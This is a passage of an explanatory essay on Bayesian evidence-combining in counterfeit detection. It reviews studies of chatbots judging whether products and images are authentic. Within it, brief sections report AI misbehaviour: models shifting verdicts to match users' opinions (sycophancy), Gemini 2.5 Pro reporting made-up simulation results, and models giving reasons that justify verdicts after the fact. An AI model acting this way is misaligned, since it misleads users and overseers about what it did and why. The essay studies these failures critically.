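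Few studies have measured how much this variation matters, but one did so with malaria medicines in Ghana. In *Assessment of the effectiveness of the CD3+ tool*, Batson, Bempong and colleagues (2016) tested a handheld device that lights up a pack and its tablets at different wavelengths, so that a person can compare them with pictures of authentic ones. No AI took part. The users flagged all 14 samples that failed a chemical test (100%) and 33 of the 70 that passed it (47%), so the ratio of the two rates is about 2.1.

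*Field detection devices for screening the quality of medicines* (Vickers, Bernier and colleagues, 2018) cites a WHO estimate that about 10% of medical products in low- and middle-income countries are falsified or of poor quality. At that base rate, a flag that is 2.1 times as likely to appear for a bad medicine as for a good one would raise the chance that the medicine is bad from 10% to only 19%.

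The true ratio may be somewhat higher, because the chemical test checked only the tablets, and some of the 33 could have been fakes with the right ingredients. However, the users also did badly with samples that were definitely authentic. Batson and colleagues sent authentic samples of five products to four sites without telling the staff that they were authentic, and the staff accepted only 30% of them.

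The pictures caused much of the problem. When staff at a central laboratory compared the five products with the picture library, they accepted only one as authentic. When they compared each product with a reference specimen, a physical item known to be authentic, they accepted all five. The samples were the same, so how often authentic items appear to have discrepancies depends partly on what the examiner compares them with. Five products are too few for a reliable rate, but a model judging a lip tint from remembered pictures is in a similar position to the staff using the library.

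Batson and colleagues collected 176 samples in Ghana but used only 73 in their main test, because the packaging of the others looked too different from their reference specimens. Manufacturers printed different packs for different languages, age groups and doses. One company that seemed to be changing its branding had different logos or manufacturer names on its packs. A model might well mistake a different manufacturer name for proof that a pack is fake.

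The same device did much better in a test described by Vickers and colleagues. On 203 packs of artesunate, another malaria medicine, it caught 98.4% of the fakes and wrongly flagged none of the authentic packs. A ratio measured on one product may therefore be badly wrong for another, even when the method is the same.

### How a clue loses its value

Counterfeiters can lower a clue's ratio by correcting their mistakes. In the worked example, if they cut the share of fakes with a typo from 80% to 20%, the ratio would fall from 4 to 1, and a typo would no longer be evidence either way. If they cut it to 5%, a typo would make an item more likely to be authentic.

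An error that is rare among authentic items can remain strong evidence of a fake even when few fakes contain it. Suppose only 0.1% of authentic items have a typo, and counterfeiters cut the share of fakes with one from 80% to 1%. Typos are then 10 times as common among fakes as among authentic items, down from 800 times, so finding one is still strong evidence. But 99% of fakes now have none, and a shopper who looks only for typos will accept them all.

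A valid lot code is now only weak evidence that an item is authentic. Most of Wirecutter's suspected counterfeits had valid codes, because anyone can copy one from a box in a shop. An invalid code is still a strong warning. For now, the number 112505 on Grover's package A helps identify fakes because it recurs on fakes from different sources. Even if the counterfeiters copied it from a real tube, it would appear on only a small share of authentic tubes. But Grover has published the number, and a counterfeiter could remove it by replacing one piece of metal in the mould.

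Several people who deal with counterfeits think packaging is becoming a weaker guide. In Well+Good's *A Dermatologist Lays Out 4 Ways to Spot Counterfeit Skin-Care Products*, the dermatologist recalls fakes with missing seals and print that rubbed off, but says the packaging can now look almost identical. Which? researchers sometimes noticed a difference only on their second or third check. These are impressions, not measured trends, and counterfeiters' spelling may be improving more slowly than the rest of their packaging. According to Healthcare Packaging's *Want to prevent knock-offs?*, counterfeiters have become good at copying print quality and colour but often still get the spelling wrong, a description that fits Package A.

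AI could change this quickly, as a participant in the online discussion of Grover's test warned. Counterfeiters have the same chatbots as their customers, so before printing they can upload a draft of a box, correct whatever the chatbot finds, and repeat until it finds nothing. They only have to do this once for all the copies they print, whereas each shopper has to check again.

Grover answered that moulding patterns or the surface finish of a pill would be harder to fix. Research on medicines gives this some support. Vickers and colleagues describe a handheld meter that measures how glossy a tablet is, and its results for two fake malaria medicines agreed with those of other instruments. Grover's own lab has built a device that counts the particles a pill releases as it dissolves in water (Bernstein, 2026, *New test dissolves threat of fake drugs*). To pass tests like these, a counterfeiter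 would have to change how they make the pill, which is more work than correcting the text on a box.

But these devices take measurements that a chatbot can't take from a phone photograph, and the gloss test was very small. Physical traits also vary among authentic goods. Vickers and colleagues describe a colour-measuring device that classed 25% of authentic packages and 15% of authentic tablets as fake. With 25% of authentic packages flagged, the ratio can't exceed 4, even if the colour is so hard to copy that the device flags every fake.

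A flaw that counterfeiters can't easily fix will stay common among fakes, but someone still has to find out how common it is among authentic items. For the missing ridges around package A's batch number, that would mean examining authentic tubes from every factory that makes them.

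## How separate observations are combined into a verdict

A chatbot rarely reports just one discrepancy. Gemini listed five for package A, and the verdict depends on their combined weight. If the clues are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Suppose a typo has a ratio of 4 and a mismatch between box and tube has a ratio of 10. At a 2% base rate, the odds of a fake start at 1 to 49 and rise to 40 to 49, a probability of 45%. Signs of authenticity have ratios below 1, so they lower the odds. An intact seal with a ratio of one quarter would bring them down to 10 to 49, a probability of 17%.

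Clues are independent here if, among fakes, the presence of one does not make another more or less likely, and the same holds among authentic items. The clues on actual packages are often not independent, so correct observations with correct ratios can still produce a wrong verdict.

### Counting one cause several times

If Grover is right that the misspelt ingredient on package A came from a bad scan, the same scan could easily have produced three typos. Suppose that 80% of fakes and 20% of authentic items carry text from a faulty scan, and that such text always has the same three typos. Seeing all three is then four times as likely on a fake as on an authentic item, which is the same ratio as for one typo. If 2% of items are fake, the chance that an item with these typos is fake is 7.5%. Someone who treats the typos as independent will multiply 4 × 4 × 4 to get a ratio of 64 and put the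 chance at 57%. If 67% of items are fake, the same mistake only raises the answer from 89% to 99%, so double counting distorts the estimate more when fakes are rare.

A shared cause among the fakes doesn't settle the matter, though, because the ratio also depends on how typos occur on authentic labels. These figures are again illustrative:

| How the three typos occur | Fakes with all three | Authentic items with all three | Ratio | Chance of a fake at a 2% base rate |
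|---|---|---|---|---|
| Together on fakes and on authentic items | 80% | 20% | 4 | 7.5% |
| Independently on both | 51.2% | 0.8% | 64 | 57% |
| Together on fakes, independently on authentic items | 80% | 0.8% | 100 | 67% |

In the last case, three typos are stronger evidence than simple multiplication suggests, because most fakes have all three and hardly any authentic item does. Grover's guess about the scan concerns only the fake, but authentic labels also come from a shared print file, and a brand that missed one error in the file may well have missed others. Typos therefore probably cluster on authentic labels too, which would put the ratio for three typos well below 64.

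*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested whether language models count one source several times. Each of its 2,976 artificial cases had a hidden answer and two sources, and each source gave three reports, each right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly a source's reports depended on each other, so every case had one correct probability. Three agreeing reports from one source counted fully if they were independent, but were equivalent to only 1.7 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3, 1.3 at 0.6, and 1 if they were exact copies.

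Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighted the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave three copies of one report the weight of 2.9 reports, which, starting from even odds, would raise a justified confidence of 65% to 86%. GPT-6 Luna gave partly dependent reports too little weight. Opus and Sol reasoned briefly before answering, while Haiku and Luna ran without reasoning, so the difference may come from the reasoning rather than the models' general ability.

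Telling a model to count each source once is a risky correction. In the same test, that instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies. But when the reports were independent, it made Opus and Sol discard good evidence, and their typical error rose from almost zero to about 21 percentage points.

The prompt given to these models specified how the reports depended on each other. A photograph of a lip tint doesn't include that information, so a model has to work out that one scan could explain three typos, and then let that affect its answer. Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, came closer to this situation by describing the sources in words. They wrote scenarios in which two sources disagreed, then changed one feature at a time and measured how a model's choices changed. Changing whether the reports rested on independent observations or on a shared one shifted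 GPT-5.4's choices by 70 percentage points, Claude Opus 4.7's by 55 and GPT-6 Sol's by 0.7. GPT-6 Sol instead followed the source with the better track record and reversed its choice whenever the researchers swapped the two records.

These scenarios had no single right answer, so neither habit is an error in itself. But GPT-6 Sol nearly ignored whether the observations were independent, while its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, weighted evidence almost perfectly when the dependence was given as a number. A model that can do the calculation may still not do it when the facts are described in ordinary words.

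### Searching only for faults

A package has far more than five details to check, because any word, logo, colour or seam could differ from what the examiner expects. If each of 40 details independently has a 5% chance of looking odd on an authentic item, the chance that none of them looks odd is 0.95^40, or about 13%. Authentic items will have two odd-looking details on average, and 87% will have at least one. That percentage approaches 100% as the examiner checks more details.

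How strongly one odd detail among 40 suggests a fake depends on how often details look odd on fakes. Suppose each detail has a 10% chance of looking odd on a fake and a 5% chance on a genuine item. The odd detail then has a ratio of 2, meaning it is twice as likely on a fake. The 39 details that looked normal are evidence too. Each has a ratio of 90% to 95%, or about 0.95, which is negligible alone, but together they multiply to 0.12, which more than offsets the odd detail.

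| Odd details among 40 | Ratio if only the odd details count | Ratio if all 40 count |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 8 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.8 |

If an inspection of a package covers 40 details and finds three that are odd, those three alone seem to make a fake eight times as likely relative to an authentic item. Once the 37 normal details are included, the inspection gives practically no evidence either way. Finding only one or two odd details is a reason to trust the package more than before the inspection. Even five would raise a 2% chance of a fake to only 9%, while counting only the odd details would put it at 40%.

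A list of red flags provides only the information for the middle column. To fill in the rest, the examiner must also record what looked right, but Gemini's reasons for its verdict on package A were all signs of a fake. Leaving out the normal details matters less when a single clue is very strong. If a label named a manufacturer that doesn't exist, and that clue had a ratio of 800, the combined ratio would still be about 97 after including 39 normal details.

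A model that searches for faults also reports some that don't exist. Tan, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Visual Anomaly Detection and Reasoning in AI-Generated Images*, used a chain of GPT-4o prompts to list everything implausible in 21,539 AI-generated pictures, such as heavy pipes that rest on a man's shoulder without denting his jacket. Although one step had the model verify its own findings, human checkers accepted only 5.9 of the roughly 8 anomalies it listed per picture, and rejected or were unsure about the rest. These pictures had many real anomalies because they were AI-generated. If the same search made as many mistakes on authentic photographs, it would list about two faults in each.

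### Questions that ask for more red flags

Grover's request for "other red flags" contained no information about the tube. Gemini had already called the tube counterfeit, so the request didn't show that Grover had doubts of his own. By Bayes' rule, the request should not have changed the probability of a fake, and only further details in the photographs could have done so. In practice, such a request leads the model to search again only for signs of a fake, and the longer list then looks like a stronger case.

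People probably ask "Is this fake?" more often about fakes than about authentic items, so a model can reasonably treat a suspicious first question as weak evidence of a fake. But it should not agree with users merely because they have an opinion, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *BASIL* (2025) describes a way to measure how much sycophancy changes a model's judgments. Researchers ask for the model's estimates, use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability they imply, and compare it with the probability the model gives.

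Suppose a model puts the chance of a fake at 7.5% and raises it to 30% when the shopper adds "I think it's fake". That increase would be justified only if shoppers said this about five times as often about fakes as about authentic items. But a shopper who asks a chatbot because they can't tell the difference says it about equally often for both.

The false warnings in the LADBench test showed that leading questions can strongly influence models in practice. A suggested answer can also override what a model would have concluded alone. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) recorded which answers twelve models favoured on their own, then gave them an answer that supposedly came from a tool or a user. In one example, a calculator gives 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, when the correct answer is 127. An ideal reasoner would multiply its earlier odds, at full weight,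 by a ratio for the new evidence. On arithmetic problems, the models kept only 20% to 65% of that weight, measured on a logarithmic scale. At 40%, a model that originally favoured one answer by 9 to 1 would favour it by only 2.4 to 1 before considering how reliable the suggestion was.

The models gave up less of their own view when a suggestion came from a user than when it came from a tool. They also accepted wrong answers more readily when they tended to make the same mistakes themselves. If a model has learned from advice on counterfeits that small flaws mean a fake, a user's hint that an item is fake may therefore be unusually persuasive. This is an inference from results on sums and science problems, as Kawada and Kellis didn't test product photographs.

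### The same weakness in human experts

Long before anyone tested chatbots, psychologists found that people are better at noticing details than at combining them. In the 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, Robyn Dawes concluded that people, especially experts, are "much better at selecting and coding information than they are at integrating it".

One of his examples is close to the case of package A. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features for each, and then rated how severe the disease was overall. The overall ratings had practically no relationship with how long the patients lived. But a statistical formula that used the recorded features did predict survival, which means the doctors had seen the right things and lost the information when they combined them into one rating.

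The formulas in Dawes's review are linear models, which multiply each variable by a weight and add the results. A proper linear model uses the weights that best fit past outcomes. An improper one sets them some other way, such as by making them all equal. Surprisingly, Dawes found that improper models also beat the experts. For instance, 29 clinical psychologists used 11 scores from a personality test to judge whether 861 patients had psychosis or neurosis. Their judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the later diagnoses. Equal weights gave 0.34, and only five of the psychologists did better.

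Equal weights work because experts already know which variables matter and whether each one raises or lowers the prediction. Moderate errors in the weights then change the result very little. A formula also always gives the same answer for the same inputs. Formulas that imitated a particular expert's past judgements usually predicted better than the expert, probably because they applied the expert's own policy more consistently. Chatbots are inconsistent too, as the repeated questions about missing parts showed.

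The finding has held up well. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which the psychologist Paul Meehl discusses a review of 136 studies from many fields. Experts' informal judgement came out ahead in no more than 5% of them. Medical diagnosis is a partial exception, because simple prediction rules have rarely beaten doctors in the few direct comparisons. Much of the difference between doctors and rules in these comparisons seems to come from how readily each diagnoses disease.

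That exception points to a limit on how far Dawes's result applies to judging authenticity. He used correlation, which measures how well a method ranks people, arguing that most social decisions mean choosing the best from a group. Equal weights might rank 100 lip tints from least to most suspicious, but a shopper with one tube needs to know whether it is fake, and a ranking doesn't show how suspicious a tube must be to count as fake.

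### Observations and verdicts in tests with pictures

Tan and colleagues' test, AnomReason, comes closest to checking whether vision-language models show the same gap. They compared what 17 existing models wrote about AI-generated pictures with the anomalies that the human checkers had accepted. One score measured how well a model described what was odd, and another measured how well it explained why. A perfect score on either was 1. Sixteen of the 17 models scored higher at describing than at explaining. InternVL3-8B had the widest gap, scoring 0.4552 for describing and 0.3676 for explaining.

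The second score measures explanations, not verdicts, so it isn't evidence that models see well and judge badly. Every picture in that test was AI-generated, so the test couldn't show whether models can tell real pictures from generated ones. The score compares a model's text with a reference text that GPT-4o wrote. Explanations probably vary more in wording than descriptions do, which would lower the score even for sensible explanations. Using GPT-4o's text as the reference may also be one reason why GPT-4o did so well.

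In a second test, the same team did ask for verdicts. They mixed in real photographs and had the models say which pictures were AI-generated.

| | Describing anomalies | Explaining them | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.4908 | 0.4562 | 87.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.3755 | 0.3127 | 85.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.4926 | 0.4353 | 77.6% |
| GPT-5 | 0.3760 | 0.3212 | 75.2% |
| InternVL3-8B | 0.4552 | 0.3676 | 62.8% |

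Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 described anomalies equally well, but Gemini's verdicts were correct 10 percentage points more often. InternVL3-8B described anomalies better than both, but its verdicts were much less accurate. Across all 17 models, the correlation between description scores and verdict accuracy is about 0.5, so description scores account for only about a quarter of the variance in verdict accuracy.

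This is better evidence that a model can be good at spotting discrepancies and still misjudge authenticity, but it doesn't show where the judgment goes wrong. InternVL3-8B may have combined its observations badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro may instead have recognised AI-generated pictures from textures or lighting that it didn't list, or it may have detected many anomalies and mentioned only a few. All of these models are at least a year old.

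Training can greatly improve a model's verdicts. In *Can Vision-Language Models Reason about AI Edits in Images?*, Udayanga, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, on four collections in which half the pictures had been edited. Before training, the model was right 54.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The team then had it write out its reasoning and rewarded it for correct verdicts and for marking the edited area. Its average accuracy rose to 80.8%, ranging from 59.0% to 95.1% across the collections. This doesn't show that the model got better at combining evidence, because it may simply have learned to notice better clues.

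### How well models update when they have the numbers

Researchers have tested the combining step directly, without pictures, by comparing language models' probabilities with those given by Bayes' rule. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found serious limits in how well models updated their beliefs over several interactions. Google Research's summary of this work, *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, notes that untrained models often fall back on simple rules, such as assuming that every user wants the cheapest option. The models improved when Qiu and colleagues trained them to imitate an ideal Bayesian reasoner, and the skill carried over to new subjects. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) reports that larger and more capable models follow Bayes' rule more closely even without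 such training.

Reasoning before answering makes a much larger difference. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested models on two tasks. In one, models identified invented proteins from laboratory results and were given all the probabilities they needed. In the other, they played Twenty Questions and had to estimate for themselves how well each animal fitted an answer. Without reasoning, every model ended with at least 30 percentage points less probability on the right answer than an ideal reasoner. With reasoning, models from 2026 solved the simpler protein problems almost exactly. The best of them, Gemma-4-31B, also stayed mostly consistent with its own estimates over ten answers in Twenty Questions.

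A harder version of the protein problems called for a computer simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but couldn't run one, and reported made-up results. When the researchers let it run code, it wrote a proper simulation and matched the ideal reasoner.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested how well models combine a growing number of clues. They gave models a table of past cases, each with up to five yes-or-no features, and asked for the probability of an outcome in a new case. Leading models with reasoning on made no errors with one feature or none, but errors appeared at three features and grew at five. Some of these may not be errors in combining the features, because the outcome depended only on how many features were present, which the prompt didn't mention. The models did better when Sun and colleagues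 scored them against a different reasonable assumption.

These results strongly suggest that language models can combine evidence. A current model that reasons before answering can multiply ratios, allow for dependence and apply a base rate, at least when a prompt supplies the figures. Grover had switched on Gemini's "Thinking" setting, so arithmetic probably didn't limit the model's verdicts.

A photograph, however, doesn't come with these figures. The model has to estimate how often each discrepancy occurs on fakes and on authentic items, decide which clues share a cause, and remember the details that looked normal. Twenty Questions is the closest of these tests to that situation, but it measures only consistency. If a model wrongly believes that authentic cosmetics almost never have typos, it will confidently call a genuine product fake because of one smudged letter, even if its arithmetic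 is correct.

Models also seem to be less consistent across conversations than within one. Filbry and colleagues asked three models for probabilities of related events, such as a film's rating falling in different ranges. When they asked the questions in separate chats, the answers usually contradicted each other in more than half of the 30 scenarios. Within one chat, the share fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single scenario for Gemma-4-31B. A shopper who asks in one chat how likely a tube is to be authentic, and in another how likely it is to be fake, may get two figures that don't add up to 100%.

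### From a probability to a yes or no

Turning even a correct probability into a verdict requires deciding how likely a fake must be before the answer is "fake", which depends on how bad each kind of error is. If accepting a fake is four times as bad as rejecting an authentic item, "fake" is the better answer whenever its probability exceeds 20%. Three typos from one scan give a probability of only 7.5%, but counting each typo as separate evidence raises it to 57% and changes the verdict to "fake".

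Sun and colleagues measured this step separately by giving GPT-5.5 the probability and the costs, so that it only had to choose. It chose reliably with moderate reasoning, but without reasoning it made the choice that followed from the figures only 87% to 90% of the time. In Grover's test, Gemini had no costs to work with, so any threshold it applied must have come from its training.

Udayanga and colleagues' work shows how training can accidentally shift a model's threshold for calling a picture edited. Their model got a fixed reward for correctly calling a picture untouched. For correctly calling one edited, its reward was the overlap between the area it marked and the area that had really changed, which was usually small. Suppose the fixed reward is 0.8 and the typical overlap is 0.2. The model then gets a higher average reward by answering "untouched" unless it is over 80% sure of an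 edit. The researchers warn that with a badly chosen reward, the model learns to call every picture untouched. This could happen however well it recognised the edits. A different training scheme could in principle bias the model towards calling everything fake.

### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

The discrepancies a chatbot lists may not be the ones that led to its verdict, although all of this assumes they are. Gemini's answer on package A gave the verdict before the reasons. A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so the listed reasons can't have produced the verdict, although similar reasons may have appeared in the intermediate steps.

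Kawada and Kellis found that a model's judgment of an answer can have almost no effect on whether it uses that answer. When they asked models to check proposed solutions to logic puzzles, the models correctly rejected the invalid ones. When the same invalid solutions were presented as outside evidence, the models adopted 93% to 100% of them. In the most extreme case, a model rejected every invalid solution when checking but adopted every one when solving.

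The researchers could also tell from a Llama model's internal state whether it had judged a solution valid, but pushing that state in either direction left the model's decision effectively unchanged. The same kind of push changed the decision in a Gemma model, so the disconnect isn't universal. When the researchers altered an answer by intervening in the network, the model's stated judgement could change afterwards to fit the new answer. An explanation of that kind justifies the answer after the fact, even if each sentence sounds like a step towards the conclusion.

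Training a model on verdicts alone doesn't ensure that its written reasoning is true or led to its answer. Udayanga and colleagues rewarded their model only for giving the right answer in the right format. The examples they print often mention sensible clues, which makes the reasoning plausible but doesn't show that the verdict depended on it.

A more direct check is to change the supposed reason and see whether the answer changes, as Zhang and colleagues did. Qwen3.8-27B correctly identified the more reliable of two sources 99.5% of the time, yet its choices never changed when the researchers swapped the sources' track records. GPT-5.4 identified the better source every time but changed its choice after the swap in only about 6% of cases. Both models could have truthfully named a source's record as a relevant fact even if it had little or no influence on their choices.

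The equivalent test for a lip tint would be to correct the misspelt ingredient in the photograph and ask again in a new chat. If the verdict stayed the same, the misspelling wasn't necessary for it, though other clues might have been sufficient. The three identical verdicts reported for Grover's packages would be expected if the details had little influence, but also if a one-sided search had found enough of them on every package.

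## How often the verdicts are right, and in which direction they err

Researchers can measure how often a chatbot's authenticity verdicts are right by giving it items of known origin, but hardly anyone has done this with physical products. *AgentVista* (2026), a collection of difficult tasks for AI agents, includes one pair of Dior trainers. Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for authentication guides and reference pictures and correctly judged the trainers counterfeit, but a tool that calls everything fake would also have been right. As of early December 2026, there seems to be no published test of chatbots on a large set of authentic and counterfeit goods. There also seem to be no results on product authentication for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

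The best evidence comes from tests of whether a model can tell photographs from AI-generated images, because researchers can produce hundreds of fakes and know which ones they are.

### A test with 1,400 pictures

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) built SLED-1400, a dataset based on the kind of photographs people submit in small legal disputes. It has 200 authentic pictures of things like cracked screens, spoiled food, dented cars and receipts, along with 1,200 synthetic counterparts. To make the counterparts, GPT-4o described each authentic picture, and six image generators each produced an image from every description.

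In the first half of the study, 136 lay people each judged ten authentic and ten synthetic pictures and could not zoom in. In the second half, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-VL-235B each judged all 1,400 pictures once. The people and the models answered "real", "synthetic" or "unsure", and gave reasons and a confidence rating from 1 to 7.

People were right 64.8% of the time when they made a decision. They called 35.8% of the authentic photographs synthetic and missed 34.6% of the synthetic ones, so they erred about equally in both directions. None of the four models called an authentic photograph synthetic, but on average they caught only 44.1% of the synthetic pictures, and their success depended heavily on which generator made the picture.

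| Generator | People's detection rate | Models' average detection rate | Chance that a picture is synthetic after a model calls it real (starting from 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Plus | 93.0% | 97.6% | 2% |
| Hunyuan-Image-3.0 | 83.1% | 86.4% | 12% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image | 62.4% | 40.3% | 37% |
| Flux-2-Max | 51.0% | 19.8% | 45% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 52.5% | 14.8% | 46% |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Image | 48.5% | 5.9% | 48% |

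On the hardest generator, Gemini-3-Pro-Image, the best of the four models was Gemini 3 Flash with 14%. Qwen3-VL-235B caught 1%.

Overall accuracy is a poor way to compare the models with people. The models scored between 41.9% and 63.8%, all below the human 64.8%, but six sevenths of the pictures they judged were synthetic, compared with half of those people judged. A tool that called everything synthetic would have scored 85.7% on the models' set. If authentic and synthetic pictures count equally, the models averaged 72.0% and did better than people.

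People judging receipts often saw the details correctly but misjudged what they meant, as happened with the lip tints. They called 51.3% of authentic receipts synthetic, the highest rate for any category, for reasons that included creases that didn't join up, warped paper and uneven text. Real receipts have all of these, because thermal paper creases and cheap printers misalign. Gemini 3 Flash, by contrast, was most accurate on receipts, with 90.0% correct across authentic and synthetic ones.

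The human figures would probably differ in everyday life. The participants knew that some pictures were synthetic, which may have made them more suspicious than someone looking through photographs of a damaged parcel. Images from older generators were also easier to spot. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that US adults recognised about 71% of the images from early versions of Midjourney, but only 54% of those from generators released since 2025.

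### What each verdict is worth

The models called 100% of the authentic photographs real, but they also called 94.1% of the Gemini-3-Pro-Image pictures real. They were therefore only about 1.06 times (100 ÷ 94.1) as likely to call an authentic photograph real as one of these fakes, so a "real" verdict offers almost no reassurance. If a picture were equally likely to be authentic or to come from that generator, the verdict would lower the chance of a fake only from 50% to 48.5%.

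The same model's "synthetic" verdicts are strong evidence, because it gave none to the 200 authentic photographs. That sample is too small to show exactly how strong the evidence is. By the usual 95% standard, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 1.5%. At that rate, "synthetic" verdicts would be about 4 times as common for pictures from the hardest generator as for authentic ones, and about 29 times as common for the whole mix of six generators. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the ratios would be 59 and 441.

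If 2% of the pictures are fakes from the hardest generator, a ratio of 4 raises the chance that a picture is fake to only 7.5%, while a ratio of 59 raises it to 55%. Someone would have to test the models on thousands of authentic photographs to find out which ratio is closer to the true one.

If a tool calls everything fake, that verdict has a ratio of exactly 1 and provides no evidence. Suppose the tool improved slightly, so that it gave the verdict "authentic" for 5% of authentic items and 1% of fakes. A "fake" verdict would still provide almost no evidence, with a ratio of 99 to 95, but the rare "authentic" verdict would be five times as common for authentic items as for fakes. In general, a verdict that a tool gives almost every time is weak evidence, whichever verdict it is.

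On the hardest generator, people distinguished authentic from synthetic pictures better than the models did. They called 48.5% of the synthetic pictures synthetic, compared with 35.8% of the authentic ones. Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5% detection rate as no better than chance, but people who couldn't tell the difference would have called both kinds synthetic equally often. Participants were about 1.25 times as likely to call a picture real when it was authentic as when it was synthetic. Their "real" verdicts were therefore weak evidence of authenticity, but stronger than the models', for which the ratio was 1.06.

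Confidence ratings could in principle make up for a crude verdict. People were right about 30% of the time when they gave a confidence of 2, and 82% of the time at 7. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 65% at a confidence of 5 to 29% at 7. The test set exaggerates this drop because it is mostly synthetic, so a model that confidently calls hard fakes real scores worse than it would on a set with more real items.

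A comparison that doesn't depend on the mix takes one synthetic and one authentic picture at random and checks whether the synthetic one got the more suspicious answer:

| | Verdict alone (ties count half) | Verdict and confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 66% | 75% |
| People | 65% | 69% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66% | 61% |

GPT-5.1's confidence ratings added useful information, so it was apparently less sure about some of the fakes it called real. The two Gemini models' ratings added almost nothing, and Qwen's made the ordering worse. Even GPT-5.1's ratings would help few users, since 87% of those ratings were a 6 or a 7.

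### Stock phrases and shared mistakes

When GPT-5.1 called a picture real, 96% of its reasons used stock phrases such as "no AI artifacts visible" or "textures look natural". The figure was 79% for Qwen3-VL-235B, 45% for each Gemini model and 14% for people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the reasons, so the percentages depend on another model's judgement, but the differences are large. The two models that used such phrases most also missed the most fakes.

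One synthetic picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced raw tomatoes. A participant judged it fake, reasoning that nobody would serve burnt food that way. All four models called it real with a confidence of 6 or 7, and GPT-5.1 cited the natural lighting, textures and small imperfections. The surfaces were convincing, but none of the models treated the odd meal as a reason for doubt.

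The models also tended to be wrong about the same pictures. The correlation between any two models' errors ranged from 0.66 to 0.84, compared with 0.26 to 0.34 between people and any one model. All four models missed the same 38.8% of the synthetic pictures. If each had missed pictures independently at the average rate, all four would have missed the same picture only 9.9% of the time.

That comparison exaggerates how alike the models are, because some generators' fakes are hard for every model to detect. If the models' errors were independent within each generator, their detection rates imply that all four would still miss about 29% of the fakes. Whatever the reason for the shared errors, someone who asks a second chatbot about a good fake will probably hear "real" again, and the second answer adds only a little evidence. The human majority and the model majority were both wrong on 15.2%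 of the pictures.

### Other tests with pictures and video

SLED-1400 tested models from late 2025. Two tests published in September and October 2026 used slightly newer models, none of which was close to reliable.

In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) mixed real photographs with about as many realistic AI-generated pictures. Gemini 3 Pro gave the right verdict 84.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 82.0% and GPT-5.2 63.6%. Five human experts scored between 63.3% and 68.2%.

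The same test included multiple-choice questions about specific features of the pictures, such as geometry, texture and consistency with general knowledge. GPT-5.2 answered between 71% and 95% correctly in 12 of the 13 categories, and 61% in the other. It did at least as well as Gemini 3 Pro in most categories, yet scored 20 percentage points lower on its verdicts. This is some of the clearest evidence that a model can inspect a picture well and still misjudge whether it is authentic.

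Comparing the model's answers about features with its verdicts isn't conclusive, because a question about a feature tells the model where to look and offers a few possible answers, while a request for a verdict does neither. Zhao and colleagues also don't report the two kinds of error separately. GPT-5.2 may have called a picture fake only when the evidence was very strong, as GPT-5.1 did in the SLED-1400 test. Training on similar examples raised the accuracy of one small open model's verdicts, those of Ovis2.5-9B, from 56.4% to 93.0%, although the training and test pictures came from the same generators.

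The October test used only faces. In *Beyond Generation*, Salamon, Franqueira and Li (2026) gave six models 50 real portraits and 350 synthetic ones. GPT-5.2 did best, with an average of 78.8%, and ByteDance's Seed 1.6 did worst, with 56.8%. These averages combine real and synthetic faces, so they don't show in which direction the models erred.

When shown a real and a synthetic face side by side and asked to pick the synthetic one, GPT-5.2 was right 82.5% of the time, but Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 62.6% to 45.5%. With synthetic faces made by Gemini 3, Gemini 2.5 was right only 21.3% of the time, picking the real face as the fake in almost four pairs out of five. Guessing would have given 50%, so the model must have detected some difference between the faces and drawn the wrong conclusion from it.

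Salamon and colleagues also checked the reasons the models gave for ten of the single pictures. They found no invented details and judged that even the wrong verdicts came with reasonable arguments. Only one person did the checking, so other people might disagree about what counts as reasonable.

Video is even harder. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was the best general-purpose model, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its detection rate and specificity) of 63.4%. It scored 74.5% on videos from one generator but 54.3% on those from another, which is hardly better than guessing.

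### Chatbots as fact-checkers

Journalists and fact-checkers have tested chatbots with search tools on news pictures of real events. These trials are closer to everyday use, but none can show how often chatbots are right in general. The kinds of errors found depended largely on which pictures the testers chose.

CJR's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025) describes a trial by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked whether each was real, who took it, where and when. Every chatbot called at least one photograph AI-generated, and ChatGPT's o4-mini-high did so for six.

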